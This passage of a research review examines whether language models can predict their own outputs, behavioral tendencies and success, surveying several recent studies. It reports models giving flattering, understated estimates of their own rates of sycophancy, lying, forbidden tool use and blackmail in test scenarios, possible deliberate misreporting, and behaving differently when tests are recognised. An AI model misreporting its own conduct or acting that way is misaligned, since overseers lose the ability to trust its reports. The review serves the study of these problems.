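ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other way is to ask the model which sentence is better English and compare the probabilities of its two possible replies. This gives a second number, ΔMeta. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar when asked, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than another model's ΔDirect.

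For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, the researchers correlated A's ΔMeta with B's ΔDirect. They measured how similar A and B were by correlating their ΔDirect scores. If models had privileged access, the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect would be higher when A and B are the same model than their similarity predicts. The researchers found no such increase in the grammar experiment or in a second experiment on predicting the next word. In the grammar experiment, a model's replies correlated with the probabilities of its close relatives about as well as with its own, and the correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models.

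This does not refute *Looking Inward*, because Llama and GPT-4o also did poorly before their fine-tuning. Both papers found that models have little usable self-access by default. Neither settles whether fine-tuning gives a model access to something only it has, or teaches it to use knowledge that a closely related model would share. Someone could test this by repeating the original experiment with a model nearly identical to the target as the outside predictor, trained on the same examples.

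*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this, but for internal features instead of outputs. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that responds to some kind of text, such as the names of cities. The researchers fed features of Llama-3.1-8B into several models and trained each model to describe what the features respond to. They then tested the models on new features and on whole activations, the complete pattern of activity at one point in the network. Scores are out of 100.

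| Model giving the description | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (version tuned to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The 70B model is much larger, and its internal activity has a different number of dimensions, so it needs a map from the target's activity to its own. It did far better when the researchers trained that map beforehand to line up the two models' activity. The previous version of Llama did as well as the target. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own features, but they also suggest that similarity of internal activity predicts how good the descriptions will be. I think their table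 supports the claim about similarity better than the claim about privileged access.

Two other tasks in the same paper are harder to explain this way because they include no near twin. In one, models predicted what Qwen3-8B would output if someone replaced part of its internal activity. After training, Qwen's description was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's 54.1%. In the other, models predicted how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint, and Qwen scored 83.4% to Llama's 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% and 8.9% on the two tasks. The 25-point advantage on the second task is large, but it could still reflect the differences between Qwen and Llama.

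*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations written by other models that gave the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior, even when the other models were stronger. But the other models all came from different model families, so this comparison also excluded the models most similar to the one being explained.

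### A self-advantage without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that recent frontier models predict themselves better than other models do, with no fine-tuning at all. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- A model predicts a particular word of its response, somewhere from the first to the tenth.
- It predicts which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
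- It reads one of its own responses and picks out which of five similarly worded questions produced it.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

Across the tasks, models predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them on average (p = 0.021). The clue game contributed little to this result because every model in the results table scored above 90% on it.

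Similarity is more of a problem in Introspect-Bench than in *Looking Inward*, because the outsiders get no training on the target, whereas GPT-4o had thousands of examples of Llama's behavior. If each model predicted every model's output by working out what it would write itself, it would predict itself well and the others badly, without any special ability to distinguish itself from them. A comparison with the average outsider also doesn't show that a model beats the outsider most like it.

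The ethical dilemmas avoid this problem by allowing a comparison within a single model. GPT-5.2 answered each dilemma immediately, answered it after written reasoning, and predicted, without reasoning, what it would eventually decide. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to its long-term behavior. I'm less sure, because being asked for an eventual decision may just make a model consider the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to the reasoned one without any prediction of itself. Their study of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, is compatible with this explanation. When the model had to predict its decision, its attention spread more widely over the text of the dilemma, which they conjecture leads to a broader analysis.

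### When the outsider does just as well

Most of the positive results use narrow tasks, such as naming a letter or saying whether a hint mattered. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds a more varied test from behavior that models show in ordinary use. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of many real prompts and looks for unexpected behavior. An AI agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

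Each such experiment provides a yes-or-no question about whether a given edit would substantially change how often the model behaves in a certain way. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer these questions about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples each time. On more than a thousand new questions about each target, the other model predicted the target's behavior as well as the target did. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read only the conversation and had no training on either target. So most of what a model could use to predict itself was also available to a capable outsider.

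Zeng and colleagues got a similar result after training models on questions about edited prompts. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. But a self-advantage appeared for one pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on estimates of how often an edit would change the answer.

The contrast with the 25-point advantage on hints is puzzling, because that result also came from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Privileged access may be fragile, since *Looking Inward* also found none for hints. Or a broad task may need more data, because the target and the other model would both have to learn how the target generally behaves before the target could benefit from any privileged access. More training on CHIVE's questions could test the second explanation. If it is right, the target should eventually gain an advantage.

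The same researchers also gave an outsider information about the target's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions about Gemma either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read activations. One tool answers questions about the activations in ordinary language, another writes a description of each activation, and a third lists the active features. None of the tools helped Opus, whose AUROC was 0.814 without a tool and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the tool that writes descriptions, with an AUROC of 0.654 compared with 0.793 without it.

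The descriptions often mentioned both what the edit would change and the behavior in question, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. Among the edits that did change Gemma's behavior, only 0.6% came with an explicit statement of the cause. Better tools might do more than these current ones, and a model may be able to use its own activity in ways the tools cannot. But the result is consistent with the difference between a report of current processing, such as "I am now processing the number 347," and a claim about future answers.

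### What should count as privileged access

Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling other models. He attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, roughly the concepts it uses to process text. GPT-4o can learn many facts about Llama, but it has to represent them in its own concepts, which may differ from Llama's. On this reading, the disagreement over whether similarity or privileged access explains the advantage is partly about words, because sharing Llama's abstractions is a large part of being similar to it. Llama would then predict its own outputs better than GPT-4o could, but little or no better than a nearly identical model could.

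Lindsey does not think the cross-prediction results show that models are aware of their own processing. He would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states and call knowledge of the form "given this prompt, I would answer that way" self-modeling or self-simulation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar distinction in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They agree that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but say it does not require a "second-order" representation, meaning one that is about another of the model's representations. They compare models to computer programs. Every program uses values in memory, but only some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Similarly, a model that internally arrives at "Fuji" and extracts the "u" has used a value, but it need not have represented that "Fuji" is what it would say.

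Self-knowledge of competence may not need anything second-order either. If a model could reliably predict its answers by simulation, those predictions would be useful regardless of the mechanism. The more important question here is whether the model predicts its answers better than an outside observer could.

Song and colleagues base their definition of introspection on this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (ICML 2026). They were answering Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, whose more permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause it. Song and colleagues reply with the case of a man whose temperature someone takes while he sleeps. When he wakes up, he reads the thermometer and correctly says that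 he has a fever. His report is accurate and his fever helped cause it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

They therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The models in their temperature experiments failed this test, apparently because they were judging the style of the sentence. When the instructions asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was.

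It is less clear how the definition applies to *Looking Inward*. Song and colleagues say that it found evidence of privileged self-access, which is true if the third party is another model trained on examples. But a third party might also be allowed to run the target. Asking Llama to name the next animal takes about as much compute as asking it to predict the second letter of its answer, and at temperature 0 reading the letter off the actual answer is always right. Llama's score of 48.5% is poor by comparison. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

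To judge a model's competence at multiplication, an outsider could use the compute needed for one short answer to run the model on one of 810,000 problems, but the result would reveal very little about the rest. If the model could accurately state its success rate in an answer of the same length, it would clearly predict better than an outsider with the same compute and no earlier results. Simulating itself would cover only one problem at a time, so the model would need some general information about its own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that when models predict rates of behavior from a record of past results, another model can use the same record at least as well.

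## Whether a model knows its own tendencies across situations

A tendency is a rate over many inputs, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects. Competence is also a rate, so if models can't tell how often they give in to users, they may not be able to tell how often they multiply correctly either.

Predicting a rate is different from predicting one output. If Llama simulates itself, the second letter of the animal it would name next may be available in the same pass that reports it. A rate, such as giving in on 30% of law questions, doesn't seem to be available in this way. The weights determine the rate only through what the model does with each law question, and no single pass goes through them all. Even if the model could simulate 20 of the questions while answering, its estimate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈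 0.10). The model might instead have stored the rate as a fact, like the boiling point of water, but its training would have had to supply that fact.

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar propose this account in *Strangers to Themselves*. They call it an interpretation because they did not look inside any model. They measured how well models predict their own rates on nine evaluations. Seven cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans, knowledge of exam subjects, sycophancy, choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme scenarios involving blackmail and leaks. The other two put the model in charge of an airline's customer service and count how often it breaks the rules for an insistent customer or hands the customer to a human. The researchers compared fifteen ways of predicting these rates for twelve model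 configurations from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

### Sycophancy, one subject at a time

The sycophancy evaluation uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model answers 20 questions in each subject. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. If a model gets 15 law questions right and then gives up six of those answers, its rate for law is 40%.

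The researchers also describe the situation to the model and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. They score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects. Suppose a model gives in 10% of the time in mathematics, 30% in history and 50% in law, and predicts 20%, 25% and 30%. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise linearly with the rates, even though they are too low by 5 points on average. A model that predicts the same number for every subject scores zero. The correlation therefore measures whether a model can predict in which subjects it gives in most, and the researchers report errors in the overall level separately.

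Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. If the true rate is 40%, an estimate from 15 answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a *noise ceiling* for each model on each evaluation, which is the correlation a perfect predictor would be expected to reach. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, nine because the model never showed the behavior and six because the measurements were too noisy.

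Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. In another version of the test, the model saw each actual question with the user's objection and estimated what it would do, and the researchers averaged its estimates within each subject. This raised Llama's correlation to +0.20. But the average rate at which other models gave in correlated more strongly with Llama's rates (+0.37), and the researchers could compute it without asking Llama anything.

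### Asking about AI in general

A model might predict its own rates fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has knowledge of itself in particular, it should predict its own behavior better when the question is about itself. These are the mean correlations across all nine evaluations, except that the two rows using past rates leave out the blackmail scenarios:

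| Information given | Who answers, and about whom | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
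| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between the self question and the general one was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03).

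The +0.35 is a slightly unfair comparison for the model because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which tends to cancel out errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against every model's behavior. On that measure, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's own rates and +0.25 with the other models' rates. In a smaller test, six models predicted how accurate each of the six, identified by name, would be in various exam subjects. The other five models all predicted Llama 3.3's pattern of strengths better than Llama 3.3 did.

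Difficulty working out a rate in a single pass cannot fully explain these results. When the models were given the exact items, they only had to judge one at a time, and the researchers did the averaging. Part of the problem must therefore lie in judging individual items, which fits Binder and colleagues' finding that models barely predict even their own single outputs without training in self-prediction.

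Self-knowledge can only show up where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy is specific to a model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model could therefore predict its strongest subjects quite well without knowing anything about itself, and perfect self-knowledge would hardly improve its predictions. For rule-breaking in the airline evaluation, about 97% of the reliable variation is specific to a model. Self-prediction with the exact items reached only +0.11 there, but that result covers seven situations per model, and the model saw only the opening of what could be a long exchange.

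Some evidence suggests a small self-specific signal. After the researchers accounted for other models' average behavior, self-predictions made with the exact items still correlated with the model's rates at +0.12 (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20). This could reflect self-knowledge, or a careful reading of the items that the average of other models doesn't capture.

Other work gives a more favorable picture of models' self-reports. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities, then asked them in separate queries which of two entities a user should donate to. The two rankings were almost identical (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). Models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less. However, stating a preference for an entity and recommending it are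 very similar tasks, and the comparison does not test whether another model's preferences would have predicted the advice just as well. When they told models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a given entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no clear relationship.

A model's explanations of particular answers can also help predict its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the mistakes other models made when predicting the best models' behavior. But those predictions were about how a model would answer a related input, not how often it does something across situations.

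### A bias toward flattering answers

Models consistently gave more favorable answers about themselves than about AI in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models had the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models that had only a description estimated rates 7 points higher for themselves than for AI in general. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

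The bias was most obvious for forbidden tools. Models nearly always answered that they would never use one, which understated the true rates by 42 points on average. Part of the reason may be that models treat "would you" as a question about what they ought to do, and answer it without estimating a frequency. In a follow-up with smaller models, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the final question was changed to AI in general.

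Asking about AI in general does not always give a more accurate answer, though. When the behavior was choosing wrong exam answers to earn points, models' estimates for themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI in general were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, the average size of the error was similar, at 25 points for the self question and 27 for the general one. The general question removes much of the tendency to understate, but it does not make individual estimates more accurate.

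### Larger models

Frontier models did not do detectably better than smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for their direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher (interval −0.12 to +0.17). Frontier models scored +0.36 when given the exact items, compared with +0.32 for smaller models, and did as well when the question was about AI in general.

The interval is too wide to rule out a real improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better direct self-reports (r = 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12). The models were queried between June and August 2026 and used little or no reasoning, so the result may not hold for stronger models or for models that reason at length before they predict.

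Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge several other limits. All nine evaluations are public, and models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Some of the safest models never misbehaved, which left nothing to predict. Asking for a single number may lose information that a model could express in a longer answer, and the experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Before scoring the test data, they wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, of which nine held, one held partly and three failed. In one of the failures, an apparent self-advantage on exam accuracy and forbidden tools in the earlier data did not reappear, which further weakens the case for self-knowledge.

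### Training moves the target

Models may lack this knowledge only because nobody trains them to have it, but such training could change the behavior it teaches them to predict, because the same weights produce both the predictions and the behavior. Suppose a model gives in on 40% of law questions, and training teaches it to say "40%". If the training also makes it more stubborn, so that it now gives in on 25%, its prediction is wrong. Someone could measure the new rate and train again, but this might change the behavior again. The process succeeds only if it reaches a fixed point, where training the model to predict its current behavior leaves that behavior unchanged.

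Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this on four models, using questionnaires in which a model says whether it would do or agree with something. Each training example listed several similar questions and asked how many of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate. The researchers then tested how much more often a model endorses something when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", a quantity that varies a lot between models.

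All four models became much better at predicting their own behavior on new topics. Gemma 4 31B's behavior changed little, and after training its predictions had a correlation of 0.949 with its new behavior and 0.942 with its old behavior. Qwen2.5 72B changed more, and its predictions fit its old behavior (0.949) better than its new behavior (0.851). Llama 3.3 70B changed most, but its results are unclear. Blandfort and Pawar write that its predictions partly describe its old behavior, but their table shows a correlation of 0.934 with its new behavior and only 0.736 with its old behavior, which would mean the opposite.

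Training on rates improved some models' direct self-reports about demographic bias, but not their self-predictions across the evaluations generally. Training on single outputs, following Binder and colleagues, raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response from 45.8% to 73.6%, but raised its mean correlation on direct self-reports of rates only from +0.18 to +0.19. Qwen3 30B improved from 34.2% to 70.2% on single outputs and from +0.13 to +0.20 on rates. This is the best evidence here that predicting single outputs and predicting rates are separate skills, whether or not the single-pass account explains why.

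### Predictions that follow the behavior

Guo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained models on examples of the models' old behavior, but the models' predictions of how an answer would change without a hint fit their new behavior better than their old behavior.

This held even when the researchers changed the behavior with other training. In one experiment, they taught Qwen3-8B answers to invented science questions, such as how to label a "sorvian crystal specimen", but gave it no examples of predictions about those questions. It still correctly predicted, 90.5% of the time, what it would answer without the hint and whether that would differ from its answer with the hint. A model that had learned to predict itself but had not seen the invented questions did no better than chance at predicting the retrained model. In four further experiments, the researchers added more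 ordinary training material, including real user conversations and warm, empathetic replies of a kind that makes models more sycophantic, and the predictions changed with the behavior each time.

The two sets of results do not really conflict. Guo and colleagues did not ask for a rate but for how one answer depends on one part of a prompt, which a model may be able to work out in a single pass. They also penalized changes in behavior during training. Without the penalty, their model's predictions fit its old behavior better than its new behavior, as Qwen2.5 72B's did.

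The training method may matter as well. Blandfort and Pawar used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Guo and colleagues mostly trained all the weights. When they tried LoRA, the predictions favored the new behavior only if the set of added weights was fairly large. They cannot yet fully explain when the effect appears. They had expected it to depend on the training examples staying close to the model's current behavior, but faster training made the effect stronger even as the behavior drifted further from it.

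Someone could still estimate a rate by asking a model trained in this way to predict its behavior on each of 100 questions and averaging the predictions. This would take roughly as much computation as running the model on the 100 questions and counting, and it would not mean that the model could state the rate when asked directly.

### People predicting themselves

People's knowledge of their own behavior has some of the same weaknesses. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot tell what caused their behavior. Observers who only heard a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as its participants, which suggests that both relied on common beliefs about why people act. Models' answers about themselves may likewise come from common beliefs about AI assistants.

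People show a bias similar to the models' when they predict their own behavior. They overestimate how likely they are to buy a flower for charity, vote or cooperate when money is at stake, according to an article in The Psychologist, but they are roughly right about how often their peers do these things. In such studies, according to another article in The Psychologist, researchers ask one group to predict both their own behavior and their peers', then put a similar group in the real situation and count what people do.

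Helzer, in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, reports that people's predictions about themselves correlate with later outcomes as well as their peers' predictions do, but that peers are less overoptimistic. The results for models are closely similar. Asking models about themselves shifted the level of their answers without making the answers track behavior any better.

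In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, researchers unobtrusively recorded participants' daily behavior for four days and found that people close to the participants predicted it as accurately as the participants themselves did. The National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) presents a theory that would explain this, in which people know their own inner traits best, such as how anxious they are, while others who know them well are better judges of visible behavior, such as how funny or assertive they are.

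The likeness between models and people has limits. A friend has usually watched someone for years, but most of the other models in *Strangers to Themselves* had seen nothing of the model they turned out to predict. They were answering about themselves, and their answers matched that model's behavior because AI models resemble each other. People also remember some of what they have done, while a language model usually starts a conversation with no record of its earlier ones. The flattering answers may have different causes too. People may give too much weight to what they hope to do, while a model that denies it would ever use a forbidden tool may be repeating the kind of answer its training rewarded.

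## How well models predict their own success

An experimenter can test a model's claim to be competent by asking it to estimate its chance of success on each of many problems and then having it attempt them. The average of these estimates is effectively the model's prediction of its overall success rate. To estimate well, a model has to consider both what it would answer and whether that answer would be right.

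### Before and after an attempt

*In-advance confidence* is the probability of success a system states before it attempts a task. *After-the-fact confidence* is the probability it gives to an answer it has already produced. The two can differ greatly because the answer is new evidence.

Suppose a model answers 356,188 to 482 × 739. The digits of 482 add up to 14, and 1 + 4 = 5. The digits of 739 reduce to 1 in the same way, so the digits of the product must reduce to 5 × 1 = 5. Those of 356,188 reduce to 4, so the answer is wrong. A model can use this check, which it could run on anyone's answer, to correctly reject its own answer even if it had no idea beforehand that it would fail.

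Only confidence stated before attempting a problem tests whether a model knows its own competence, because competence covers problems it has not tried. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction. It treats "is this answer correct?" as a question about the world, even when the model wrote the answer, and "can you answer this?" as a question about the model. In the paper's experiments, a model had no way to tell its own text from text someone else had supplied.

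Seeing its finished work does not always help a model judge whether it succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work, though the differences were not always significant. *AgentTime* (2026) had models score their own finished programs without access to the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their programs by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores in the mid-90s to some runs that earned less than 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its programs by more than 10 points.

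Confidence before an attempt is harder to measure in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. If someone asks such a model for its chance of solving a short coding task, it may solve the task in its hidden reasoning, check the solution, and report its confidence in that solution. The experimenter would then have an estimate made after the attempt instead of before it. Telling the model not to solve the task is not enough, because the experimenter cannot see whether it does so anyway.

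A model that reasons before estimating its chance of success may solve the task first, so its estimate is no longer a prediction. Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut avoided this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by giving models no reasoning tokens on short tasks. The estimates then concern what a model can do without reasoning, which may be much less than it can do in ordinary use. They also used tasks that a model cannot finish by reasoning alone, such as repairing a large program, where it has to run commands and see what happens.

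### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The largest model had 52 billion parameters.

The researchers first had the model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times at temperature 1. If it got 20 right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" into the training data, so the ideal estimate of its chance of answering correctly was about 67%. They then added a value head, a small extra output that turns the model's internal activity at the end of the question into a probability. They trained the model and the value head together, and the model produced its estimate without writing an answer.

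On new trivia questions, the estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Kadavath and colleagues then tried the same trained model on other kinds of task. They also trained a second version on four kinds of task, but kept the school math problems out of its training:

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
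| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School math problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some ability to tell success from failure carried over from trivia to every other task, though it was weak for stories and school math. More of it carried over in larger models.

Calibration transferred much less well. The trivia-trained models were mostly underconfident on new tasks, and on the story passages the 52-billion-parameter model gave low estimates almost regardless of the question. Training on four kinds of task corrected this on the stories, but on school math, which was still new to the model, it turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

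The trivia-trained model's probabilities separated the sums it would get right from those it would get wrong very well (AUROC 0.928), usually by being higher for the former, but they were too far from the real success rates. Their Brier score was 0.194, which fell to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better.

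The estimates also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, it gave itself 78%. A good predictor should adjust in this way, since the article changes the conditions under which the model answers. Hints for math problems also raised the estimates, though misleading hints raised them less than good ones did.

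### Coding tasks and contracts

Kadavath and colleagues had to train models specially to get their estimates, but Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked ordinary models to give their chance of success as a percentage. Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the prompt, they warned the models that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake.

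All the models overestimated their success rate, but most distinguished their successes from their failures better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell and AUROC rose.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure and whether they act on their estimates of success. A model received nine job offers in a row, each to write one Python function. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. It could see all its earlier decisions and their results.

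The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every task would therefore earn an expected profit of zero, the same as declining every task. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would accept only the tasks it could do and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

Suppose a model gives itself a 70% chance on one contract. By its own estimate, the expected profit from accepting is

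0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1 = $0.40

so it makes sense to accept. But suppose the model only solves 45% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. The real expected profit is then 0.45 × $1 − 0.55 × $1 = −$0.10. The decision was reasonable given the estimate, but the estimate was wrong and the model should have declined.

A model may also care more about losing a dollar than about winning one. If *w* is the money it has so far and *u* measures how much it values each amount, it should accept when

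p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) > u(w)

where p is its estimated chance of success. Suppose that it has no money yet, that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and that a loss matters one and a half times as much as a gain, so u(−1) = −1.5. It should then accept only if p is above 60%. With an estimate of 70% it accepts, and with one of 55% it declines.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates of success. Each model consistently accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below, and every model was averse to risk. The models made poor decisions mainly because they overestimated their chances.

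The model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have made the decision fit the estimate. This consistency therefore does not show that the estimate expresses a belief that would guide the model's behavior in other situations.

Only some models learned from their results. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success fell much less, as one would expect when many estimates are near the threshold for accepting a contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling which tasks they could do. After eight contracts, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

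In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. On each problem, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. After every call, it estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. Even the first estimate was not strictly made in advance, since the model had already made one call.

For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each problem, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first call. The Sonnet models quickly became confident about problems they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates more informative.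 But their confidence also rose gradually on problems they would fail, and this eventually outweighed the gain.

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to sort four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than comparable models without reasoning, averaging 68.3% against 68.7%.

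However, the ranking task may be a fairly weak test of whether models can predict their success. A question counted as easier if the model got it right, and when two questions had the same result, the one it answered in fewer tokens counted as easier. The reasoning models got 88.2% of the questions right, so they would get both questions in a random pair right about 78% of the time (0.882²). The correct order of those pairs would depend only on the length of the answers. Ezra and colleagues also asked models whether they would answer various questions, some about dangerous topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted this correctly only 32% of the time. When models were wrong, they had usually expected not to answer and then did.

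### Newer models

The newest models in the contract experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Work from 2026 still finds overconfidence, but the amount varies a lot.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from a description alone. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41 points. All the models gave lower estimates on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell by more. Kaddour and colleagues report an even larger gap for some agents, which predicted success 77% of the time and succeeded 22% of the time.

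In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have scored. Still, it more often than not gave higher probabilities to the problems it resolved than to those it didn't.

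Part of this gap comes from how the model chose the problems. Even if its estimates are right on average, some will be too high, and selecting the problems with high estimates picks out many of these. The model will therefore look overconfident on the problems it selects. This effect probably cannot account for the whole 51-point gap. Khaitan and colleagues also call their results exploratory and do not treat them as success rates for a fixed amount of effort, so the model might resolve more of the problems if it worked on them for longer.

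Models are often overconfident. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models monitor and regulate their own thinking, mentions several likely causes, including training on human preferences, the length of the tasks, and data in which failure and uncertainty are rare. The experiments above do not separate these causes.

### Robots in simulated homes

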